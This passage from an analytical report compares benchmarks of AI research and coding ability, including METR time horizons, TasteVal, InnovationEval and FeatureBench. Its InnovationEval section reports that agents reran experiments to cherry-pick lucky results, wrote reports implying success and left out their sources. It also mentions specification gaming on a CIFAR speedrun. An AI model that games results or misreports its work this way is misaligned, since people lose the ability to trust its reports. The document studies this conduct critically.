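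To find the doubling time, the researchers plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, which is nearly twelve doublings in about six years. The line fitted to all the models gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

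Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than any single model's horizon. All the models attempt the same tasks, so if those tasks are unusually easy for AI, every horizon is too long but the slope hardly changes. They also noticed that o3 was above the trend line, which suggested that progress had sped up.

The January 2026 revision, which METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes, supported that suggestion. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly to deal with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring and tasks that were easy to cheat on. The suite grew to 228 tasks, and the number that take people eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. Over the whole period since 2019 the doubling time stayed at 196 days, partly because METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models. For newer models it was much shorter:

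| Task suite | Models released | Doubling time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 170 tasks | Since 2023 | 165 days | 129–211 days |
| Revised, 228 tasks | Since 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 days |
| Original, 170 tasks | Since 2024 | 109 days | – |
| Revised, 228 tasks | Since 2024 | 89 days | – |

Within each suite, the doubling time is shorter for the more recent models, which is evidence that progress accelerated. The trend is also steeper on the revised suite than on the original, but that difference comes from the change in tasks, since the models hadn't changed. On the revised tasks, the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, but still considers the revised suite an improvement.

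The choice of benchmark can matter even more. Kwa and colleagues calculated a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. They suspected that the difference came from the estimates of human time. SWE-bench Verified's annotators estimated how long a repair would take an engineer who knew the project, which may understate the time an outsider would need for the easier repairs. That would make early models' horizons too short and later growth look too fast.

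### Errors in the human times

METR's own data on how long tasks take people is weakest for the longest tasks. It measured how long people took on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the other 26. Measuring more would be expensive, because four attempts at a 40-hour task would take 160 hours of professional work, and some of those attempts would probably fail.

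An error that affected all tasks equally wouldn't change the doubling time. If every human time were twice what it should be, every horizon would be too. But the newest models' horizons depend mainly on the longest tasks, so an error that grew with task length would distort the trend. If METR's experts overestimated the time for those tasks in particular, recent progress would look faster than it was.

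*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried such uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, presumably because the people who failed would have needed longer than those who succeeded.

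ErnestScribbler couldn't test one possible bias without more data from METR. If stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, an average professional would take longer on those tasks than the recorded times. Recent time horizons would then be too short, and real progress would be faster than the published trend.

Another problem is that multiplying human time by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. METR assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the shape of this relationship from the data, which gave better predictions on held-out tasks. They found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose in nearly a straight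 line elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But their result means that a doubling of the time horizon is not a fixed gain in ability, even within METR's own suite. Comparing it with a doubling on some measure of design would be harder still.

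### Running out of hard tasks

By early 2026, the best models could do most of the tasks in the suite. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a Planned Obsolescence essay by a METR researcher, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model passes nearly every task, its success curve crosses 50% at a length where the suite has few tasks, and the estimate then depends on a handful of failures. At 3.6 months per doubling, going from 5.3 to 66 hours would take about 13 months, so the measurement couldn't distinguish between models a year of progress apart. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

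In January, Cotra expected the longest horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. After the Opus 4.6 result came out in February, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

METR released an updated evaluation in November 2026, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks that models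 can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

A 40-hour week is well above Cotra's January forecast and well below the later one. The doubling time of about 110 days falls between METR's January estimates for models since 2023 and for models since 2024. The essay *METR time horizons now 10x year* found a doubling time of about 3.5 months among models from 2024 and 2025, and included a scenario in which progress slowed to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026. There is no sign of such a slowdown in the November figure. The longer tasks should also make it easier to tell strong models apart, if the human times for them are reliable.

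"A work week" here means a week for someone new to the project. In a small experiment on METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the code's maintainers. The contractors' times also predicted the agents' success better than the maintainers' times did. If the 5-to-18-fold gap held for longer tasks, a maintainer could do a contractor's 40-hour task in two to eight hours.

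### What kind of work the horizon measures

Until the November update, the time horizon mostly measured execution. METR kept the tasks self-contained and well specified, partly to be fair to both people and agents, and a program can score them. Most of them resemble the named function or the misspelling feature from the online shop example, and some resemble the measured target. Even the task of speeding up the trading program tells the agent to use a particular method, writing custom CUDA kernels (small programs that run on a graphics processor). The seven RE-Bench tasks leave more of the method open, but they were a small part of the suite.

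The pass marks also limit what the horizon can show about design. An agent that found an approach twice as good as any person's would get the same credit as one that barely reached the human score.

A long task requires more of an agent than a series of short ones does. METR's typical example is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem, so the agent has to remember what it has already tried. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts to find out why horizons had grown, and credited better tool use, better reasoning and code, and a greater ability to adapt after mistakes. An agent needs all of these to carry out a plan over many hours. They would also help a designer, but they don't include the ability to decide what to build.

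The November results are harder to classify because the new tasks include more open-ended ones. Some also require judgement, and models did worse on those than on coding. A horizon that combined several kinds of work would measure execution less purely than the earlier horizons did, so a change in its doubling time could come from the change in tasks.

Developers also train their models on work much like METR's tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, which is easiest when a program can assign the score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic scoring is easy. It found no comparable acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models work without external tools. Developers have not focused on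 that setup in recent training. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before the newer "reasoning" models, so it could easily have missed a change on this benchmark.

If training explains the acceleration, the gains on tasks of this kind are still real, but they give little reason to expect the same doubling time in work that is hard to score. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google already fall far short of what extrapolations of METR's chart imply.

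### MirrorCode

Tasks in MirrorCode, the program-rebuilding benchmark, are specified about as precisely as a task can be. The agent can run the original program and observe the output, so it can check how its own version should handle an empty file or a negative number by trying that input on the original. The original programmers had to decide such things for themselves.

METR's *MirrorCode preliminary results* (2026) came out in April, and Epoch AI launched the full benchmark in June (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The benchmark's 25 programs include file utilities, programming language interpreters, and cryptography and compression tools. Epoch AI bases its leaderboard on the 15 medium and large programs. Agents have to write each one in two languages, generally Go and Ada, for a total of 30 tasks. They get three attempts at each task, with up to seven days and 10 billion tokens (the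 fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 56%, and that every model failed the most complex tasks. The 19-day run cost $2,600. According to Import AI, agents struggled most with ruff, a program that checks and formats Python code, and also had particular trouble with part of a mathematics package and an email authentication library. These scores are from mid-2026, so newer models such as GPT-6 Astra may do considerably better.

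The successes were on tasks much longer than the horizons METR had measured at the time. Epoch AI estimated that the gotree toolkit would take 2 to 17 weeks of human work, or 80 to 680 hours, while Opus 4.6, the previous model in the series, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The comparison is rough, because gotree is a single success, whereas a horizon is based on a 50% success rate, and the estimate of gotree's human time spans a wide range. But Cotra had already judged in March that agents had a horizon of over 100 hours on certain extremely well-specified software tasks, and attributed the difference from METR's suite to how precisely those tasks were specified.

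Memorisation is another possible explanation, since the programs are open source and models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorisation. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, so memorisation can't be the whole explanation, though it may have raised the scores.

Rebuilding a program also involves some investigation. According to Import AI, MirrorCode is significant mainly because it shows that agents can orient themselves in an unfamiliar program by experimenting with it. Choosing which inputs to try and inferring the program's rule from the results is a modest kind of method design.

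The results also don't show that precise specification helps agents most. Agents can use the original program both to find out exactly what to build and to check their work within seconds, and either could explain the high scores. To separate the two, an experimenter could give one group of agents a complete written description of the program's behaviour without letting them run it, and give another group both the description and the program. The specification would be the better explanation if both groups did equally well, and the quick check would be if the first group did much worse.

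## Can models find their own method when the goal is measurable?

When the online shop gives the agent a measured target, it has settled the goal and the test of success, but the agent still has to find a method. Many machine-learning research tasks are like this, because researchers often know which number they want to improve but not how to improve it. Two evaluations from October 2026 tested AI models on such tasks, with results that seem opposite. In TasteVal, the best model needed less than half the computing time that human experts needed to reach the same score. In InnovationEval, agents searching for a new training method achieved at most 15% of the gain that a group of human researchers had published.

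### How TasteVal separates design from coding

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests two parts of research taste, designing experiments and interpreting their results, but not choosing problems. The model under test, called the Researcher, receives a fixed problem and a score to improve, and describes an experiment in words. A second agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it and reports what happened. The Researcher reads the report and proposes the next experiment. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, whichever model or person proposes the experiments, so this is the split-role design with a fixed executor.

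Two more language models check that the designer doesn't write the program in its proposals and that the Coder doesn't improve the plan. The first reads each proposal before the Coder sees it and rejects it if it contains code or is so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. The second reads the Coder's reports and sends back any that interpret the results or suggest what to try next. The first model agreed with Jaffe and Sherburn on all 30 trial proposals.

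Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that solutions can't end up in training data. The tasks involve text and images, and include selecting training data, training language models from scratch and modelling human preferences. One task that they published but did not use shows the kind of choices the Researcher faces. The Researcher has to select 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. A fixed program then trains a small model on the selection, and the score is how well that model predicts good-quality text, with every language counting equally.

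The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu. An equal split would give each language about 55.5 million tokens, so the model would train on the Zulu pages between four and five times. The task defines the goal exactly but leaves the Researcher to decide whether that much repetition is worthwhile, and how strictly to filter out menus, cookie notices and spam when filtering leaves even less text in the smaller languages. The Researcher can also choose the order of the documents and adjust some of the training settings.

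Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, an Nvidia processor widely used to train AI models, and at most 120 hours in total. Experiments run one at a time. The Researcher sees its scores on one set of data, but its final score comes from a separate test set that it never sees.

For the human baseline, Jaffe and Sherburn hired 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field, then worked with the same Coder and budgets as the models, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. At least two experts attempted each task. The scoring favours the humans because it takes the best human attempt on each task but averages six attempts per task for each of the 20 models in the main comparison.

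### The compute multiplier

The main measure is the compute multiplier: the computing time the expert needs to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needs. If *E*(*s*) and *A*(*s*) are the hours after which the expert and the model first reach score *s*, then

*M* = *E*(*s*) / *A*(*s*)

Two attempts rarely end at the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn set *s* to the lower of the two final scores and count the weaker attempt's full time budget as its time to reach *s*. In their example, the expert finishes with a score of 1 after 40 hours. The model passes 1 after 20 hours and ends at 1.5, so the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. A weak model gets a multiplier below 1. If it ended at 0.6 after 40 hours and the expert had reached 0.6 after four hours, its multiplier would be 4/40, or 0.1.

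They average the multipliers geometrically, so a model twice as efficient as the expert on one task and half as efficient on another scores 1. The multiplier is useful for forecasting the speed of AI research because experiments take computing time, and designing better ones has the same effect as running them on a faster processor. However, a multiplier of 2 doesn't mean that half as many processors would be enough, because the experiments run in sequence and each can build on the one before.

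The measure works badly when a model is much weaker or stronger than the expert. If a model never matches the expert's first submission, its multiplier is the same whether it came close or failed completely. A model that beats the expert's best score gets no credit for the margin, as with the 1.5 in the example. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with whichever of three references is closest to it in release date: GPT-4, the human experts or Claude Opus 5.0. They then multiply the ratios that link the model to the experts. A model 1.5 times as efficient as Opus 5.0, which is about 1.3 times as efficient as the experts, would score about 1.9.

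| Model | Compute multiplier (95% confidence interval) | Final score (best experts = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
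| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 has the highest multiplier, 2.3. Its average attempt cost $282, including the processor and all the supporting agents, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The lowest multiplier is o1's. The experts matched its final score in just under three hours, about 7% of o1's budget.

The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between them. A different set of tasks would raise or lower all the models' multipliers together, so Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single multiplier.

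### Why one measure accelerates and the other doesn't

The compute multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14.0 months before then. The new rate would multiply it by 16 in a year, and the old rate by about 1.8. The change comes at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December. When Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the analysis on resampled data, the break fell on that date in 48% of cases and usually at a nearby release in the rest. Their other variations, such as leaving out the two newest models or comparing every model directly with the experts, gave typical doubling times of 2.5 to 3.0 months.

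The models' final scores show no such acceleration. They have doubled every 14.6 months (8.4 to 29.8) over the whole period since 2023, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1.

These rates come from the same experiments, and diminishing returns can reconcile them. Suppose an expert's first submission, after 2.5 hours, scores 0.80, and each doubling of computing time adds 0.05. The expert then reaches 0.85 after 5 hours, 0.90 after 10, 0.95 after 20 and 1.00 after 40. A model that ends at 0.90 has a multiplier of 10/40, or 0.25. If its successor ends at 1.00, the multiplier is 1. The final score has risen by 11% but the compute multiplier has quadrupled, because the expert needs 30 of the 40 hours to get from 0.90 to 1.00. Among weak models, the score can rise faster than the multiplier. Going from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the score, but both results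 are below the expert's first submission, so a direct comparison with the expert would show no gain in efficiency. The chain of references reduces this problem but may not remove it.

The real results follow this pattern. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, released less than a year apart, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold while the final score rose by about 60%. Models' final scores could therefore improve at a steady rate while the compute multiplier accelerates, once the scores reach the range where further gains take a lot of compute.

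It is also possible that final scores did accelerate but eight tasks were too few to show it. The most likely date for a break in the final scores was again 11 December, but chance alone would produce a break that large about one time in eight.

The rate of progress in method design therefore depends on which measure is used. The compute multiplier is useful to a company whose experiments are limited by computing time. The final scores, which improved far more slowly, show how much better the models' solutions have become. Neither directly measures how good the designs are, and quoting the three-month figure alone makes progress sound more dramatic than the solutions suggest.

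### How much of research taste does it test?

TasteVal's tasks give quick and reliable feedback, since scoring a submission typically takes less than ten minutes and involves little random noise. Every experiment fits on one processor, whereas the largest AI companies run far larger ones. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that the multiplier depends on the choice of tasks, the budget, the Coder and the skill of the experts, and that changing any of these could also change the doubling time.

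Dividing the work between a Researcher and a Coder doesn't seem to have distorted Opus 4.8's result much. It scored 0.84 as a Researcher directing the Coder and 0.80 when it did everything itself, a difference well within the margin of error.

The 40-hour budget also doesn't count the compute a model uses to think. Opus 5.0's multiplier was 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum, so a model can partly make up for a limited supply of experiments by thinking longer about each one. This is useful when experiments are expensive, but it means that the multiplier depends on how much thinking the testers allow as well as on how good the model's judgement is.

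The transcripts show some weaknesses in Fable 5.1's method that the multiplier does not measure. The strongest human experts used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was luck. It also put several changes into one experiment, while the experts usually tested one at a time. Fable 5.1 still reached a higher average multiplier, and it proposed about 24 experiments per attempt while the experts proposed about 49.

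Models are also weak at predicting how experiments will turn out. A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't have to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 past experiments, along with earlier results from the same attempt, and asked them to predict each score. The models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess, which repeats the last score, and the best accuracy that random noise allows. If that trend continued, they would not close 90% of the gap until 2030. A sudden improvement in these predictions probably didn't cause the compute multiplier to speed up.

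One can object that all this is metric optimisation rather than taste. A model that knows hundreds of published techniques may get a good score by trying the ones most likely to work, one by one. Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 solutions into four classes by originality. "Tuned" solutions follow an existing recipe, "composed" ones combine published parts in a new way, "modified" ones change the structure of at least one part, and "invented" ones contain a part that doesn't exist in the literature. None of the 540 counted as invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts.

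But the human experts invented nothing either. Of their solutions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. They set the baseline by choosing well among known techniques, and models now do this at least as well within this budget. Doing so takes more than blind search, because two dozen experiments are far too few to try every combination. TasteVal therefore measures a real part of method design: knowing what exists, guessing what will work and learning from the results. It gives little evidence about whether models can come up with a method that nobody has described. Jaffe and Sherburn think progress might slow if further gains require new ideas.

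In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had already made a broader criticism of evaluations that use a fixed metric. They argue that an agent can't find the right hypotheses, or realize it should start again, by raising a score step by step. When they gave agents the questions of two unpublished papers and no metric, the agents completed all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected the research.

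Jaffe and Sherburn tried a milder version of this by hiding the metric on four of their tasks. The Researcher was still told what the problem was, but had no scores, scoring program or validation data. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models usually built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data that matched its guess about the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly.

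With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts always had the metric, so their performance might have dropped as much without it. Still, the results suggest that having a ready-made check roughly doubles the performance of both an older and a newer model. If that held more widely, lacking a check would lower models' performance without slowing the rate at which it improves.

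### InnovationEval

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether agents can find a method that isn't in the literature they know. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its early results. The agents had to develop a new technique for post-training, the stage that improves a language model after it has learned to predict text, and to beat a strong existing method. The yardstick was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), published in January 2026, too late for the tested models to have learned about it.

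The existing approach is reinforcement learning in which a program marks each attempt as right (1) or wrong (0). In a widely used version called GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt gets credit equal to its mark minus the group's average. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so training encourages every token of the successful attempts by 0.75 and discourages every token of the failed ones by 0.25. A failed program may contain one faulty line and fifty good ones, but GRPO penalises them all equally. If all eight attempts fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

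Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, noticed that the model itself can often tell which part was wrong once it sees the error message or a correct solution. SDPO shows the model this feedback and then recalculates how likely the model would have been to write each token of its original attempt. The credit for a token is

log (probability with the feedback / probability without it)

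If the feedback lowers a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.1, the token gets log(0.1/0.5), or about −1.6, while a token whose probability doesn't change gets zero. The training therefore concentrates on the places where the model would do something different after seeing the feedback. On a set of competitive programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. It matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated attempts.

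In Owen and Bye's report, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. At the $2.50 per GPU-hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume, each model's full allowance would cost $7,500. The agents had to do the whole project, from thinking of ideas and writing the code to analysing the results and deciding when to stop.

Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 found anything comparable to SDPO. GPT-5.6 Sol made a small improvement, apparently by copying older methods available to it. On a generous assessment, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method also made training much slower. At similar training times, and excluding the part of the gain that broke the spirit of the task, it achieved 15%. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

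Both models nevertheless wrote reports that implied success. After making little progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results, which can make a useless change look like an improvement. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The transcripts show that both models knew that keeping the best runs would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's report omitted them. Both reports also described the new mechanisms at length but barely acknowledged the published work behind them.

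Such reports are common when agents do research. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) covers a study that found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers. Besides being dishonest, such defects hinder method design. An agent that counts a lucky run as progress will build its next experiment on something that doesn't work, and a person who wants to use the result has to check all of it. Fable 5.1's tendency not to repeat experiments in TasteVal comes from a similar weakness in dealing with noise, though the separate test set limited the damage there.

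Newer models came out before Epoch AI had finished, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper, but they still didn't match its published gain. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model with a partial version of SDPO. It didn't mention the source, although it had searched the code for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. Fable 5 didn't match the published gain even when it was given the text of the paper.

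Owen and Bye take this to mean that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them. The 15% therefore reflects execution as well as inventiveness, because an agent that falls short when given the answer would also fall short if it had to discover the answer itself.

The amount of code was probably not the difficulty. According to Hübotter and colleagues, turning a standard training program into SDPO takes only minor changes, which replace the formula that assigns credit. But they also found that training was much more stable when the teacher changed more slowly than the model it taught and the distance between the two was measured differently. An agent that tried the basic idea without these adjustments might see poor results and drop it. Judging whether a failed experiment refutes an idea or only one version of it depends on research taste as much as on execution.

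### Why the two evaluations disagree

The evaluations differ in so many ways that no single difference can explain the contrast.

| | TasteVal | InnovationEval |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 8 | 1 |
| Work of the tested model | Designing and interpreting experiments | The whole project |
| Computing time per attempt | 40 GPU-hours | 3,000 GPU-hours |
| Internet access | Yes | No |
| Human yardstick | Experts with the same task and budget | A successful published paper |
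| Newest models that did not know the answer | Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 |

Some of the contrast comes from the choice of models. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain and also performed below the human experts in TasteVal, with a multiplier of 0.59. Opus 5.5 is about four times as efficient by that measure. We can't tell how well the newest models would have done at discovering SDPO, because they may have read about it. Any test based on a published paper has this problem within months, while TasteVal can reuse its secret tasks.

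A single paper is also a small sample. If TasteVal had used only one of its eight tasks, the same model could have looked far better or far worse than the experts, depending on the task. The innovation in InnovationEval might likewise be unusually hard or easy for agents. Testing more papers is feasible. *InnovatorBench* built 20 tasks from 14 influential AI papers by removing the key innovation from each paper's code and keeping the rest working. However, its papers are public, so newer models may remember the removed innovations.

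The choice of human comparison matters at least as much. TasteVal's experts faced the same problem as the models, with the same computing time. SDPO's creators didn't have to find an improvement within a set budget, and their paper became the comparison because they succeeded. This leaves out other researchers who looked for a better training method at the time and found nothing. If one serious project in ten finds an improvement as large as SDPO's, an agent as good as a typical research group would fail 90% of the time, and two such agents would both fail 81% of the time. The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 are therefore weak evidence that they are worse than ordinary researchers at inventing methods. They are better evidence that one can't give such a model a problem and expect an innovation. The misleading reports count against the models however likely they were to succeed.

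The explanation most relevant to design is the size of the inventive step. TasteVal rewards a good choice among known techniques, while InnovationEval requires something new. This explanation fits the absence of invented solutions in TasteVal, and it would mean that models are strong at choosing techniques but weak at inventing them. But SDPO builds on two old ideas, training one model to imitate another and showing a model its own errors. Hübotter and colleagues combined them by letting the model act as its own teacher. By Jaffe and Sherburn's classification, SDPO might count as "modified" or even "composed". The step the agents failed to make therefore looks modest, although many good ideas look modest in hindsight.

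Some evidence also suggests that models can invent techniques when feedback is fast enough. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, researchers asked models to beat the speed record for training an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made no progress. Fable introduced a technique that involved downsampling (reducing the data's resolution) and cut the time from 1.98 to 1.828 seconds. As in InnovationEval, some of its apparent gains came from gaming the rules, and people had to regrade its work to tell how much was real.

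An agent can test many ideas when each trial takes two seconds, but post-training is much slower. In one set of Hübotter and colleagues' experiments, each run took about six hours on four GPUs. At that rate, 3,000 GPU-hours would allow 125 runs. That is several times as many experiments as a model typically proposed in TasteVal, so InnovationEval's agents probably had enough computing time to try a variety of ideas. But they lacked a check that was both quick and hard to fool.

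Epoch AI could give human experts the same task, with the same 3,000 GPU-hours and no access to the SDPO paper, to test whether the gap is due more to the agents' lack of inventiveness or to the choice of SDPO as the comparison. If most of the experts also achieved less than a fifth of SDPO's gain, the agents' 15% would look ordinary.

### A precise goal in mathematics

Mathematics is an extreme case of a precise goal with an open method, because a solution is either right or wrong and random noise plays no part. In 2026, the AI model Fable helped to settle the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant describes how much such a map stretches or shrinks space around each point. If other polynomials can reverse the map, the determinant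 must be the same non-zero number everywhere. Keller asked whether, conversely, a constant, non-zero determinant guarantees that polynomials can reverse the map.

The counterexample found with Fable shows that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Checking such a counterexample requires calculating the map's Jacobian determinant, confirming that it is constant, and showing that the map sends two different points to the same place, which means it can't be reversed. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that this one is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find it.

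There are far too many candidates to search by brute force. Three polynomials in three variables, with terms up to the seventh degree, have 360 coefficients in total. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be more than 10¹⁷¹ candidates. A fast check is therefore of little use without some idea of where to look, and coming up with that idea is method design.

This result makes it harder to argue that models can only rearrange published techniques. Fable 5 made no progress with a new training method in InnovationEval, yet a model from the same line contributed to a discovery that mathematicians had failed to make for more than eighty years. Differences in how the results are checked may be part of the reason. Repeating a calculation can't make a false counterexample true, so an agent gains nothing by rerunning it and hoping for luck. The agent also learns immediately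 and with certainty when a candidate fails.

The case is weaker evidence about how often models succeed, because mathematicians hear about the conjecture that was settled but rarely about the problems on which the same model made no progress. Measuring a success rate would require a list of open problems fixed in advance and a record of every attempt.

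## Can coding agents turn a stated need into a sound software system?

People who commission software usually describe a need rather than supply a score to raise or a theorem to settle, and the builder has to work out what the need requires and how to divide the system into parts. Three benchmarks from 2026 test agents on work closer to this. *FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to add a whole feature to a program. *ICAE-Bench* requires them to build a project from a short request and the answers to questions they ask. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) requires them to build or improve an AI agent for a customer. The table compares these benchmarks with SWE-bench, an older collection of repairs to Python projects.

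| Benchmark | Goal in the prompt | Interfaces | Existing code | Tests or examples the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | A report of one problem, about 195 words | Already in the code | A whole project | None of the scoring tests |
| FeatureBench | A description of a feature, about 4,800 words | Given exactly | Usually the project without the feature, sometimes nothing | None of the scoring tests |
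| ICAE-Bench | A product request of a few sentences | Some, if the agent asks | None | Some examples, if the agent asks |
| AgentSWE | A written requirement for an AI agent | How to start the agent and what it must produce | None, a finished product or a working agent, depending on the task | Usually two sample cases |

Like any test scored against a preset target, none of the four leaves goal setting entirely to the agent.

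### What agents achieve when the prompt supplies less

Zhou and colleagues made their 200 tasks by removing features from 24 Python projects. They ran each project's tests, recorded which functions the tests used, and deleted the functions that only the chosen feature needed. The agent is given the exact name, inputs and outputs of every function that the hidden tests will call, and has to write the feature again. A typical solution takes 790 lines in 16 files, compared with 33 lines in two files for a SWE-bench repair.

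Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.4% of SWE-bench but only 11.0% of these tasks, and GPT-5.1-Codex solved 12.5% of them. Both models are from late 2025. Part of the drop could come from FeatureBench's larger number of tests per task, since an agent has to pass all of them. If an agent had an independent 97% chance of passing each test, it would pass all nine new tests of a typical SWE-bench repair 76% of the time, but all 63 of a typical FeatureBench task only 15% of the time. However, Opus 4.5 passed only 43% of the new tests on an average task, so it was missing much more than a few small details.

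Many of Opus 4.5's failures were in execution. The most common error was using an undefined name, often because the feature spanned several files and the agent had updated only some of them. It also guessed how functions in other files worked instead of opening the files to check.

On 30 of the tasks, Zhou and colleagues changed what the prompt supplied:

| Model | Standard prompt | Interfaces removed | Tests shown |
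|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 20.0% | 16.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0% | 3.3% | 60.0% |

Without the interfaces, agents had to make more of the design decisions, and they solved one or two fewer tasks. Some of that loss may be unfair to them, since a sound solution fails if its function names don't match those in the tests. Seeing the tests let them solve 13 and 15 more. The tests therefore mattered far more than the interfaces, but this result, like MirrorCode's, doesn't show how much they helped by describing the expected behaviour in detail and how much by letting the agents check their work.

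ICAE-Bench leaves more of the program's structure open. For each of 480 open-source projects, a detailed requirements document was written and then cut down to a request about 4% as long. The agent can put up to 16 questions to a simulated user, which answers only from a list of the omitted requirements. The tests compare outputs for given inputs, so the agent can choose how to organise the program.

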